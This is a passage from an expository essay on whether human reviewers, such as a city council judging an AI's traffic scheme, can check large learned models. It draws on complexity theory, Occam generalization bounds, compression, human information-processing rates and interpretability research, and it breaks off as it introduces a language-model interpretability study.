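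If this worked for every problem in PSPACE, all of them would have polynomial-size circuits. Complexity theorists widely believe that some do not ("PSPACE is not in P/poly"), but nobody has proved it. Under this assumption, there are infinitely many problem sizes at which no polynomial-size circuit gives a policy whose reward is within a polynomial factor of the best possible. A stronger assumption rules out even policies that fall short by an exponential factor. Allender and colleagues note that Paolo Liberatore independently obtained similar results, though not for approximate policies.

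The theorem covers searches as well as stored answers, because a polynomial-size circuit can carry out any search that takes polynomial time. A planner therefore cannot get around the theorem by keeping a small model and thinking for a reasonable time before each move. The remaining option is a short program with far more time, which could follow the possible conversations one by one, keeping only the current one in memory. With 100 either-or events, there are up to 2^100 conversations, and following them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

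An AI planner has no advantage over its reviewer on such problems, because it has no circuit for the good policy either, however much it learned beforehand. But the result concerns specially built problems and doesn't show how common they are. A city's traffic may well have good policies of moderate size, because nobody designed it to encode the hardest problems in PSPACE.

### Simple dynamics with complicated values

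Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap between a simple model and its value function, but they limited a circuit's depth instead, which is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. As the problem grows, a circuit of constant depth can use more gates but not longer chains, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

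The first example is a row of n switches, each 0 or 1. The rule for the next state is very simple: an action flips any two switches. The planner gets a reward whenever all the switches are at 0. From 10100, flipping the first and third switches gives 00000. From 10110, no sequence of actions can reach 00000, because flipping two switches never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The value function is therefore positive exactly when the number of 1s is even.

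No circuit with constant depth and polynomial size can compute whether a row of n switches, each set to 0 or 1, has an even number of 1s. One kind of shallow circuit lists combinations of switch settings and answers yes if the row matches any of them. Each combination has to specify all n switches, because flipping an unspecified one would change the right answer. The list therefore needs an entry for every row with an even number of 1s, which is 2^(n − 1) entries, or about 9 × 10^18 for 64 switches. For the same 64 switches, a program that goes along the row and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even needs only one bit of memory and 63 updates.

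The model has to be huge because it avoids a short chain of steps. A person can state the rule behind this value function in one sentence, and a reviewer who got the very long list could, in principle, ask for that sentence instead. The theorem also doesn't apply to real neural networks, because their units add up inputs, which makes counting easy. A network with a single hidden layer of about 64 units can tell whether an even number of 64 switches are set to 1.

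Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a broader class of problems in which a pointer moves along the switches. At each step the planner either flips the switch at the pointer or lets the pointer move on. Once the pointer has reached the end, the planner earns a reward for every step it spends at the target setting. Each wrong switch takes one step to correct, so the value of a state depends on how many switches are wrong. Constant-depth circuits of polynomial size can compute the rule for a single step, but again they cannot count the wrong switches. The result also holds for most versions in which a randomly chosen simple condition decides when a flip takes effect.

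To see whether something similar happens in practice, they trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 units on five simulated robots, including a hopper and a four-legged "ant". The networks had to reproduce the robot's next state, its immediate reward, and the Q-function, which gives the total reward to expect from an action if the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. For all five robots, the relative error was largest on the Q-function.

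This agrees with the theory, but the optimal Q-function for these robots is unknown, so the networks had to copy an estimate from another learning algorithm. Errors in that estimate could have made it harder to copy. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the gap is typical of randomly chosen problems and whether it remains when circuits are allowed to be somewhat deeper.

The difference still matters for a reviewer, because a planner that avoids search by storing a value function may need a larger network than one that stores a one-step model. The department's engineers might explain in a paragraph how a single junction responds to a longer green light, but a network that scores a whole scheme without search may contain the combined effects of thousands of such responses.

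### Long plans with short descriptions

Even an enormous fixed list of actions can also have a short description. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution takes 2^64 − 1 moves, or about 1.8 × 10^19. But one sentence can describe the whole plan: move the 63 smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, then move the 63 on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack.

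One can find a particular move without going through the earlier ones. The number of zeros at the end of the move's number in binary determines which disc to move. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so it moves the third-smallest disc. A reviewer can check the method while reading almost none of the moves.

Christer Bäckström and Peter Jonsson studied the limits of this kind of compression in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2012). They looked for short descriptions of plans from which a planner can efficiently read the actions, either in order or at any chosen position. Such descriptions always exist for some restricted classes of planning problem, but they proved, under standard complexity assumptions, that this isn't true of planning problems in general. A problem that can be stated briefly may therefore have no solution that can be written in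 a short, usable form.

### Models that only a machine can use

The difference between the planner and the reviewer is that the planner can use models that are too long for people but short enough for machines. Neither the department's AI nor the council can use a policy that no feasible circuit can compute, and both can use a rule of thumb written on a card. But a computer can easily consult an 18-terabyte endgame table or a chess network with 270 million parameters, and no person could read either from beginning to end.

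If the city's traffic resembled Rule 54, the council might have two descriptions of it, a page about how individual drivers behave and the large network that the department used to choose the scheme. Every councillor could understand the page, but nobody could use it to simulate a year of traffic before the vote. Even if the page were entirely correct, the council might not be able to learn from it why the network rated that scheme above another.

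## Why a learned model must be compressible, and compared with what

The transport department's network may be too long for anyone to read, but the records of past traffic it learned from limit how long it can be and still be trusted to predict traffic on new mornings. Roughly, a model that predicts new cases must have a shorter description than the data it learned from. If there was a lot of data, a model can meet this condition and still be too complex for people to understand.

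### Why a stored record predicts nothing

Suppose the department records on 2,000 mornings whether the queue at one junction has cleared by nine. It could store each morning's measurements and outcome in a table, and predict "not cleared" for any morning that isn't there. The table would get all 2,000 mornings right, but a table like this can be built for any record, even one filled in by tossing a coin, so its perfect score is no reason to trust its predictions for new mornings. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter on learning theory, uses a similar table to explain why a good fit is little reason to trust a rule unless the rule is shorter than its data.

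A short rule that fits is better evidence, because there are few short rules. Fix a code for writing rules before looking at the data. At most 2^L rules have a description of exactly L bits. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of mornings. The chance that a bad rule gets m independent mornings right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad rule of L bits gets them all right is therefore at most 2^L · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

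ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every L-bit rule that fits all m examples is wrong on at most this fraction of new ones. This is the Occam bound, named after William of Occam, who advised against needless complexity. Blumer and colleagues introduced the approach in *Occam's razor* (1987). Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) proves a version that also covers rules of different lengths and rules that make some errors on the m examples.

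If a 20-bit rule fits all 2,000 mornings, the department can be 95% confident that it errs on at most 0.84% of new ones. For a 2,000-bit rule, which is as long as the list of answers, the bound is 69%, higher than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin.

### A limit that grows with the data

When m is large, the term ln(1/δ) hardly matters. An error rate of 1% then allows 0.01/ln 2, or about 0.0144, bits of rule per example. At 2,000 characters to a page, this gives:

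| Independent examples | Longest rule with at most 1% error guaranteed | Equivalent in text |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 140 bits | 18 characters |
| 1 million | 14,000 bits | about one page |
| 1 billion | 14 million bits | about 900 pages |
| 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10^11 bits (18 gigabytes) | about 9 million pages |

By this argument, a million training examples can justify a planner with a page of rules, and ten trillion can justify one with a library of them. The planner's model must be compressible compared with its data, but the formula doesn't limit the model to what a person can read.

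A model can also exceed the limit and still predict well, because the bound is a sufficient condition. Langford shows that for some specially constructed problems nobody could tighten the bound much without further information. Such information is often easy to get, though. If the department tests a finished model on mornings that weren't used to train it, the length L drops out and the bound becomes ln(1/δ)/m. A model that gets all of 300 such mornings right has an error rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence.

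A compressible model can also be stored in a long form. One common prediction method stores every past case and copies the answer from the most similar one. It can still work well because many of the stored cases are usually redundant and could be discarded.

The code used to measure L also matters. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) argues that the bound works because few rules are considered, whether or not those rules are simple. Its example numbers all possible rules and admits only those whose number is p^(p^p) for some prime p up to the number of data points. With 1,000 data points there are 168 such primes. The chance that any admitted rule with an error rate of 1% or more fits all the data is at most 168 × 0.99^1000, or about 0.7%. Most of the admitted rules are enormously long programs, yet eight bits are enough to identify any one of them. The argument also works for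 a random selection of about as many rules. A model can therefore be short in a code made for a particular kind of network and very long in any language that a councillor reads.

The assumption that examples are independent causes more trouble for planners. The bound applies only to new cases that arise in the same way as the old ones. If the city has never closed its main street, the bound doesn't guarantee that a model that fits 2,000 ordinary mornings will predict the first morning after the closure, however short the model is.

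### Bounds for language models

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Their training sets can contain trillions of tokens, but the tokens are not independent examples, since an article that mentions Paris once is likely to mention it again. Treating each document as a single example addresses this but leaves too few examples, because modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025, *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*).

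*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) nevertheless obtained the first bounds for such models that beat random guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compression used to obtain them was so severe that the networks wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi and colleagues found a way to count tokens instead of documents. At each token they compare the model's actual loss with the loss one would expect given the preceding text. These differences average zero in the long run even if the tokens depend on one another, and a standard inequality limits how far their average can stray. For the share of tokens that a model guesses wrongly, the result is

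expected error ≤ observed error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The square root appears because the model no longer has to fit every example. Lotfi and colleagues applied their bounds to Meta's LLaMA2 models, using a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens and versions of the models with only two bits per parameter:

| Model | Approximate size | Bound on wrong first guesses | Bound on bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
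| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 1.75 GB | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion parameters | 3.25 GB | 47.9% | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion parameters | 17.5 GB | 58.3% | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | | 99.99% | 14.97 |

The largest model is about as long as the 18-gigabyte rule in the earlier calculation, but its guarantee is much weaker than 1%, partly because nobody can predict the next word of ordinary text 99% of the time. The model's length also weakens the guarantee. By the formula, it adds about 20 percentage points to the bound, compared with about 6 for the smallest model. The largest model therefore has the worst bound of the three, although larger models in this family fit the text better.

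Lotfi and colleagues compared neural networks with tables that list how often each token follows the tokens before it. On a data set of nine billion tokens, the best table used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits per token. With four preceding tokens, the table had to store so many combinations that its bound rose to 22.4 bits, well above the 15.6 bits of random guessing. A small GPT-2 network that also used four preceding tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits. The network must have learned regularities that take far less space to store than the table.

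In another test, networks learned some number sequences generated by short formulas and others drawn at random. When the researchers stored the parameters less and less precisely, the networks forgot the random sequences much faster than the regular ones.

These bounds cover only contexts that occur in the data, with the next token newly sampled. They would not cover a language model's forecast for a scheme unlike anything in its training text.

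Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues later derived a tighter bound that accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. They consider models trained with the best split of computing power between model size and data, which is about one parameter for every 20 tokens. In a typical case with three bits per parameter, the expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound is loose, but it still limits the expected loss to about 3.8 nats, compared with about 11 for random guessing. They also find that the bound tightens as models grow, partly because larger models store less information per parameter.

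At one parameter per 20 tokens, a model trained on ten trillion tokens has 500 billion parameters, which take up about 190 gigabytes at three bits each. The training text takes up about 20 terabytes at nearly 16 bits per token. The model is only 1% as long as its data, so it is highly compressible by that comparison, but its total length still grows with every increase in scale.

### Whether learning requires compression

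The Occam bound shows that compression implies learnability. According to *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023), Blumer and colleagues left open in 1989 whether anything learnable is also compressible. Other researchers have proved versions of this converse that measure compression by how many training examples must be kept.

Suppose the department wants to know how long a queue can be before a normal green light fails to clear it, and has records of 1,000 mornings, each labelled by whether the queue cleared. It can keep only two: the longest queue that cleared, say 23 cars, and the shortest that did not, say 26. This is a sample compression scheme of size two, because the department can recover the other 998 labels from these two records, since every queue of 23 or fewer cars cleared and every queue of 26 or more did not.

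David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) prove in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* that such a scheme exists for every learnable class of rules that sort cases into categories. Their proof starts with a weak learner, which needs only d examples to reach an error rate of at most one third with probability two thirds. Different small samples give different weak rules, and a majority vote of roughly log m well-chosen rules classifies all m training examples correctly. The scheme keeps only the samples that produced those rules and a little information on how to combine them. Its total size grows as d · log m · log(d · log m), which is about 1,500 for d = 10 and a million examples, ignoring constant factors.

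Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) had already proved, in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, that for rules with yes-or-no answers, the number of examples to keep need not grow with m. It may, however, grow exponentially with the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible combination.

These theorems support the claim that learning and compression go together, but they don't produce short laws. The retained examples may be long, and predicting from them may take a lot of computation. The equivalence also weakens outside classification. David and colleagues give an example from linear regression, which predicts numbers rather than categories, where learning is possible without exact compression, although approximate compression is still possible. *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) measures compression by how much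 information a learned rule retains about its training examples. By that measure, learning implies compression on average but not in every case.

### Summaries that two observers must share

A separate argument is that useful models may be small, or at least contain small parts that people would recognise. A thimbleful of air holds more than 10^19 molecules, but for many purposes a person who knows its temperature can ignore the individual molecules. Perhaps a capable AI has to arrive at the same few quantities people use.

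Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this must happen. A latent is a quantity that an observer does not measure directly but uses to explain what it does measure. Suppose an AI and the council both observe a day's traffic in the northern and southern halves of the city, and each has its own latent. Their theorem assumes that:

1. The AI and the council give the same probability to every combination of northern and southern traffic.
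2. Each one's latent explains the whole connection between the halves, so that someone who knows it learns nothing more about the south by looking at the north.

Under these assumptions, whatever latent the council uses, the AI's latent is guaranteed to be a function of it if and only if one can work out the AI's latent from the northern traffic alone and also from the southern traffic alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with this property a natural latent.

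For example, if snow is the only thing that links the two halves, and either half's traffic clearly shows whether it snowed, then "snow or no snow" is a natural latent. The proof is short. The council's latent explains the whole connection between the two halves, so it must determine everything they have in common, including whether it snowed. Conversely, the council could use the complete northern record or the complete southern record as its latent, since either trivially explains the connection. A latent that is certain to follow from anything the council might use must therefore follow from either record alone.

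The theorem allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. The second batch almost always reveals the majority in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

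Natural latents do not always exist, because an exact one must be fully determined by each half alone and must account for all of the dependence between the halves. Suppose two junctions are each congested half the time and agree on 80% of mornings. Neither junction's state determines anything about the other's with certainty, yet the two are related, so there is no exact natural latent. If the AI used the first junction's state as its latent, that state would carry one bit of information, and someone who saw only the second junction would still lack 0.72 bits of it.

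The most useful example for distant consequences is a system in which some features last and the rest get scrambled. After enough time, the present and future states are approximately independent given the lasting features, and either state reveals those features, so they are approximately a natural latent. Next year's traffic depends on whether a bridge still stands, but the exact positions of this morning's cars soon stop affecting it. A planner looking a year ahead could ignore those positions, and the council could understand what remained.

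The theorem doesn't limit how long a natural latent can be, though. It is the smallest latent that explains the connection, but the connection may be complicated. Someone also has to find the function that translates one latent into the other, and computing it could be hard. The first assumption is also an obstacle, because an AI is most useful where it predicts better than the council, and there the two disagree. They need to agree only about the two records in question, so they may share a vocabulary for ordinary traffic but not for the intricate effects that decided the AI's choice.

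### Outcomes that large models barely predict

A large model also has no advantage where most of the outcome is unpredictable to everyone. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known test of this for human lives, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used a study of 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables per family from the child's birth to age nine. Participants also received six outcomes from age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades, eviction from the home, and a parent's layoff, and had to predict the same outcomes for the other half.

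The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for perfect accuracy. Of the 160 teams, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than when predicting the average. A benchmark with four variables (the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome) did almost as well as the best submissions and beat many of the others. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

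If the effects of a scheme are like these outcomes, a planner gains little from thousands of variables and a large network, and the council can use a formula with four variables instead. But the Challenge can't show that nobody could have predicted the outcomes better. The teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families. By the version of the Occam bound that allows errors, that many examples justify a yes-or-no rule of about 60 bits, or seven characters of text, if the rule's error rate on new families must stay within ten percentage points of its error rate on the families it was learned from. The large models may have gained little because they had too few families to learn from.

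A follow-up suggests that much of the difficulty would remain. In *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study in depth. They concluded that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large data sets. Neither study tested what an AI could do with other kinds of records, and Salganik and colleagues expect predictability to vary between outcomes, data sources and social groups.

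### Accurate predictions without a short law

Even where a short law exists, a network that predicts well may not have found it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested this with planetary orbits, which follow from Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers trained a network on orbits, and it predicted them very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of information about a new task, predicting the forces on the planets, and examined how it filled in the rest, a method they call an inductive bias probe. When they searched for a formula that fitted the network's answers, they got a nonsensical law of force.

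This is evidence that the network hadn't learned Newton's law, but it may still have learned some other short rule. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force, and a network could likewise have a short description of the orbits without the force law. The same research found that networks that did better on the probe also did better on new tasks that depended on the law. A planner that has to judge unfamiliar schemes therefore has more to gain from the law than one that only extends familiar patterns.

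*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models don't add digit by digit and carry, as people do, but use a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each favour answers of a certain kind. For 47 + 85, one heuristic might favour results from 130 to 139 and another results that end in 2. Only 132 fits both. The real heuristics are messier. The paper assigns one neuron in a late layer to two of them, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for the digit pattern 005. The numbers this neuron promotes most strongly include 5 and 005, but also 948 and 891, which fit neither heuristic.

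Such a collection can still be compressible compared with the data. A table of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and takes about 11 million bits, while the method taught in school fits on a card. A set of heuristics that gets most sums right could be far shorter than the table but far longer than the school method, and it would satisfy the Occam bound if there were enough examples. The networks that had to predict Rule 54 in a single jump may have stored such a collection.

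A councillor who inspected the traffic network might therefore find many regularities about particular junctions, hours and kinds of weather, but no general law of traffic. Many of these regularities might be easy to check one at a time at the roadside. Their combined effect on a forecast would be much harder to check, because it depends on how the network weights them relative to one another.

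## How large a model people can check

A councillor who wanted to check how the traffic network weights its many regularities would first have to read them. That could take a long time, because people take in information slowly and a trained network can hold a great deal of it.

### How fast people take in information

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, so they ignore how hard a typist presses each key, because it doesn't change the text. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

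Slow fingers don't explain the low figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so learning which one it is takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second without any turning of the cube's faces. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many activities:

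| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Following spoken English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

Several of these rates are three or four times the headline figure. The difference hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain why behaviour uses only about one bit in every hundred million that the eyes take in. The rates differ partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech, but only about 13 for the words, which are what a reviewer cares about.

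Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the research, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Including them would give a far higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and reviewing a plan is a conscious task.

A harder objection is that people may learn a lot without noticing. An engineer who has watched a junction for twenty years might have absorbed more than 10 bits per second would allow. Zheng and Meister respond with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to seeing a narrower range of angles. The range shrank from 180 degrees to about 40, so even perfect adaptation would amount to only two bits. This shows that a visible change in the brain can carry little information, but not how much the engineer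 has absorbed. Zheng and Meister concede that faster unconscious learning is conceivable, though they know of no convincing account of it.

### Fifty careers of reading

A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works for 2.88 × 10^8 seconds. At 10 bits per second, they could take in about 2.9 × 10^9 bits, or 360 megabytes. Reading an 18-gigabyte model once, the size that ten trillion training examples can justify, would take 50 such careers, or between 11 and 18 at the reading rates in the table. A councillor with one eight-hour day could take in 36 kilobytes at 10 bits per second, about 144 pages of ordinary English.

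People would read raw parameters more slowly than English. Typists slow down sharply when the characters are random, because they can't anticipate what comes next, and readers can anticipate little in a list of a network's parameters.

Reviewers can divide the work, and 2,000 of them could read the model in a year, but each would know just nine megabytes of it. A forecast may depend on how any two of their portions combine, and 2,000 portions form about two million pairs.

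The calculation also treats every bit as new to the reader. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey a lot when speaker and listener share a language, a history and a situation, because the speaker only has to indicate which part of that background applies. An engineer who says "treat it like the station junction" can draw on years of shared experience in six words. Reviewers can therefore check a much larger model than their reading rate suggests if it is built from ideas they already have. This doesn't help them check a network's parameters, which don't refer to anything they know.

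Reading is also much easier than understanding, and an early dispute about chess programs shows how far apart the two can be.

### Michie's human window

Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, recalls a chess program that Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented in 1977. It played the ending of king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing that ending well, so he had the machine work out a move for each of four million positions and store the moves in a table.

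By the reading calculation, a person could read this whole table. The side with the queen has at most 35 moves to choose from in any position, so an entry needs about five bits, and four million entries would take about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. But nobody could remember them all, and the reader would still not know how to play the ending. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* reports that Donald Michie, an artificial intelligence researcher in Edinburgh, objected that each entry gives a move without showing how or why it helps to mate the opponent.

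The opposite design stores only the rules of chess and searches the possible continuations. The rules are easy to memorise, but nobody can carry out the search in their head. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Michie called the range between these extremes the human window, where a model is small enough to remember and quick enough to work through mentally. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, therefore treats intelligibility to the user as a goal of machine learning, alongside making information more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster to deliver.

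Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program between the extremes. One replaces the table with rules that assign a move to each class of positions. The other divides the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only as far as the next goal. This greatly shortens the search, because the number of possible move sequences grows exponentially with depth. With ten possible moves at each turn, a program looking 12 turns ahead must examine a trillion sequences, while one searching three stages of four turns each examines 30,000.

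They also argue that these middle designs are more economical. Speeding up the pure search takes more and more memory for each gain, and shrinking the table takes more and more computation. The cheapest computer that can play the ending would therefore probably run a program somewhere in between, with concepts such as stages and classes of position. If this held generally, pressure to save resources would push AIs towards models that people can understand.

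The argument is only suggestive. Van Emden and Vellino assume an idealised market in computers, and acknowledge that even the cheapest real ones can handle all the endings they discuss. A program can also be much smaller than a table of every chess position, and need much less computation than a full search, yet still be far too large for a person to use. For example, a network with 270 million parameters can play whole games of chess, but nobody can play from it by hand.

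### Decision trees with and without names

Michie's colleagues tried to get models into the window by having a computer learn them. They used ID3, a program by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan that builds a decision tree from examples. Given positions labelled as won or not won, along with facts about each, ID3 picks the fact that leaves the least uncertainty about the result. It splits the positions by that fact, then repeats this on each group until every position in a group has the same result.

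ID3's decision trees classified endgame positions accurately, but chess experts could not follow them. ID3 chooses each question by how well it splits the remaining examples, whether or not the sequence of questions matches any idea a player would recognise. A reader who follows a long branch to the end knows the classification and a dozen facts about the position, but has no name for what those facts have in common.

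Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett worked around this problem with structured induction. A chess expert first breaks the problem into named parts, such as whether the king can reach the pawn in time. ID3 then learns a small tree for each part from examples, and a top-level tree combines the answers. They tested the method on the endgame of king and pawn against king, among others, and later on king and pawn against king and rook with the pawn one square from promotion. Chess experts produced working rules for both endgames with little help from programmers.

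Splitting a decision tree into parts can make it much smaller. A tree that is 12 yes-or-no questions deep can have 4,096 endings. Three trees that are each four questions deep have at most 16 endings apiece, and a fourth tree that combines their three answers has at most eight, for a total of 56. The reader can also check each part on its own, since it is named for what it is supposed to decide.

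But this works only if the problem divides into parts and the rest of the problem needs only the answers to those parts. Someone also has to find and name the parts, and Shapiro and Niblett relied on experts who already understood the ending well. The transport department's engineers could probably do the same for a single junction, with parts such as "the exit is blocked" or "a bus is waiting", but they can't name a regularity that none of them has noticed.

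### When a rule helps its reader

Later experiments tested comprehension directly by measuring whether people do better at a task after a machine gives them a rule. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton and colleagues, 2018) used rules written as short logic programs. Participants could not work out a relation between objects from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition learned by a program called Metagol. People can therefore sometimes use a rule they could not have found. In another experiment from the paper, comprehension depended on the names inside a program as well as on its complexity, which fits the experience with structured induction.

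A correct rule can also make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai and colleagues, 2020) reports trials in which people learned simple games with or without a machine-learned rule. Some rules improved their play, while others left them playing worse than people who learned without help. To explain this, Ai and colleagues update Michie's window with two proposed conditions, which *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates. A rule does harm if learning it means searching through more possibilities than working memory can manage. It gives no benefit if applying it takes at least as much mental effort as a solution that needs less background knowledge.

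The second condition rules out some very short descriptions. For example, "Choose a move after which the opponent cannot avoid losing" is correct advice for many games, but following it means examining every reply, which the player would have done anyway. A useful rule needs a shortcut, such as a pattern on the board that guarantees the win.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) studied how people judge a model's forecasts, a task closer to a reviewer's. About 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants either saw how it weighted them or saw only its forecast. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its forecasts. But they did not follow those forecasts more closely, and people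 who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

Eight weights of three digits each amount to about 80 bits, which a person can take in within ten seconds, so the participants' difficulty had little to do with how much they had to read. They had to notice when the weights gave a bad answer for a particular apartment, and looking at the weights apparently drew their attention away from the apartment. A council given a fully readable traffic model could likewise overlook a case that the model gets wrong.

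Experts can sometimes learn part of a very large model without reading any of it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, represented as patterns in its internal numbers. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another network and that seemed new compared with human games. They then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's moves. When tested on new positions, all four found more of AlphaZero's moves than they had before the training.

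The study had only four players, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual positions. The selection also favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so we can infer little from the result about the rest of the network. The grandmasters learned to find the moves of a program they already knew to be stronger, which doesn't show that they could notice when it was wrong, as a reviewer must.

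### What a shorter account leaves out

If nobody can read the model itself, its developers can offer a shorter explanation of it. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI system as a function that gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. Rao proves that an explanation much less complex than the system must differ from it in output for at least one input. Complexity again means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function.

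An explanation simpler than the system must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the explanation's shorter program would also compute the system's outputs. The system would then be no more complex than the explanation, which contradicts the premise.

Complexity here is a property of the function rather than the file that stores it, and it ignores running time. Thompson's table has four million entries, but a short program containing the rules of chess and a search method would reproduce it exactly. By Rao's measure this program is a perfect explanation of the table, but no person could use it to choose a move. The theorem's standard of simplicity is therefore too loose in such cases, because an account can meet it and still lie outside Michie's window.

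The theorem is also less severe than it sounds, because one disagreement among a trillion inputs is enough to satisfy it, and that input may never occur. For a yes-or-no function with random outputs, Rao makes the stronger claim that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This can't be right as stated, because an explanation that stored 99% of the table and guessed the rest would be wrong on at most 1%. Rao's own calculation supports the claim only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. In any case, a useful traffic model is far from random, so one has to measure how often a short explanation of it is wrong.

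Errors also matter only if they change a decision. Suppose the network scores the recommended scheme at 71 and the present streets at 64, and a one-page account of the network reproduces every score to within three points. The account then gives the scheme at least 68 and the present streets at most 67, so their order is always right. The council could rely on the account for this choice, even though almost every score it gives might be slightly wrong. If the account were accurate only to within four points, it could reverse the order.

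Rao shows that an account can be shorter still if it only has to hold near one case. A council voting on one scheme doesn't need an account of all the others. If a small change in traffic can alter the forecast only slightly, one number is accurate enough for all sufficiently similar mornings. The simplest way to cover every morning with the same accuracy is to divide the range of each measurement into, say, ten intervals and store one forecast for each combination. This takes 100 forecasts for two measurements and 10^20 for twenty. Some functions have much shorter descriptions, so 10^20 is an upper limit.

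A short account of the network can be accurate for almost all schemes and still fail for the one that reaches the council, because the planner recommends whichever scheme scores highest. Suppose the account agrees with the network on 99.9% of the 1,048,576 variants in the earlier example of 20 junctions. The two then disagree on about 1,000 variants. If the network scores some of these unusually high, the planner will tend to recommend one of them.

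The plan may still be good despite such a failure. The network may have found a real advantage that the account is too crude to include, it may have made an error, or it may have been trained towards a goal that the council doesn't share. In each case the short account would give no reason for the choice, and the council should then ask for a more detailed account of that scheme. Rao concludes that no regulation can require unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error together. A regulator could avoid much of that conflict by requiring accuracy only for the comparison on which the decision depends.

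### How much of a language model fits into words

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal numbers to find out what it computes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most direct attempts to turn those numbers into words. The researchers worked mainly with Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

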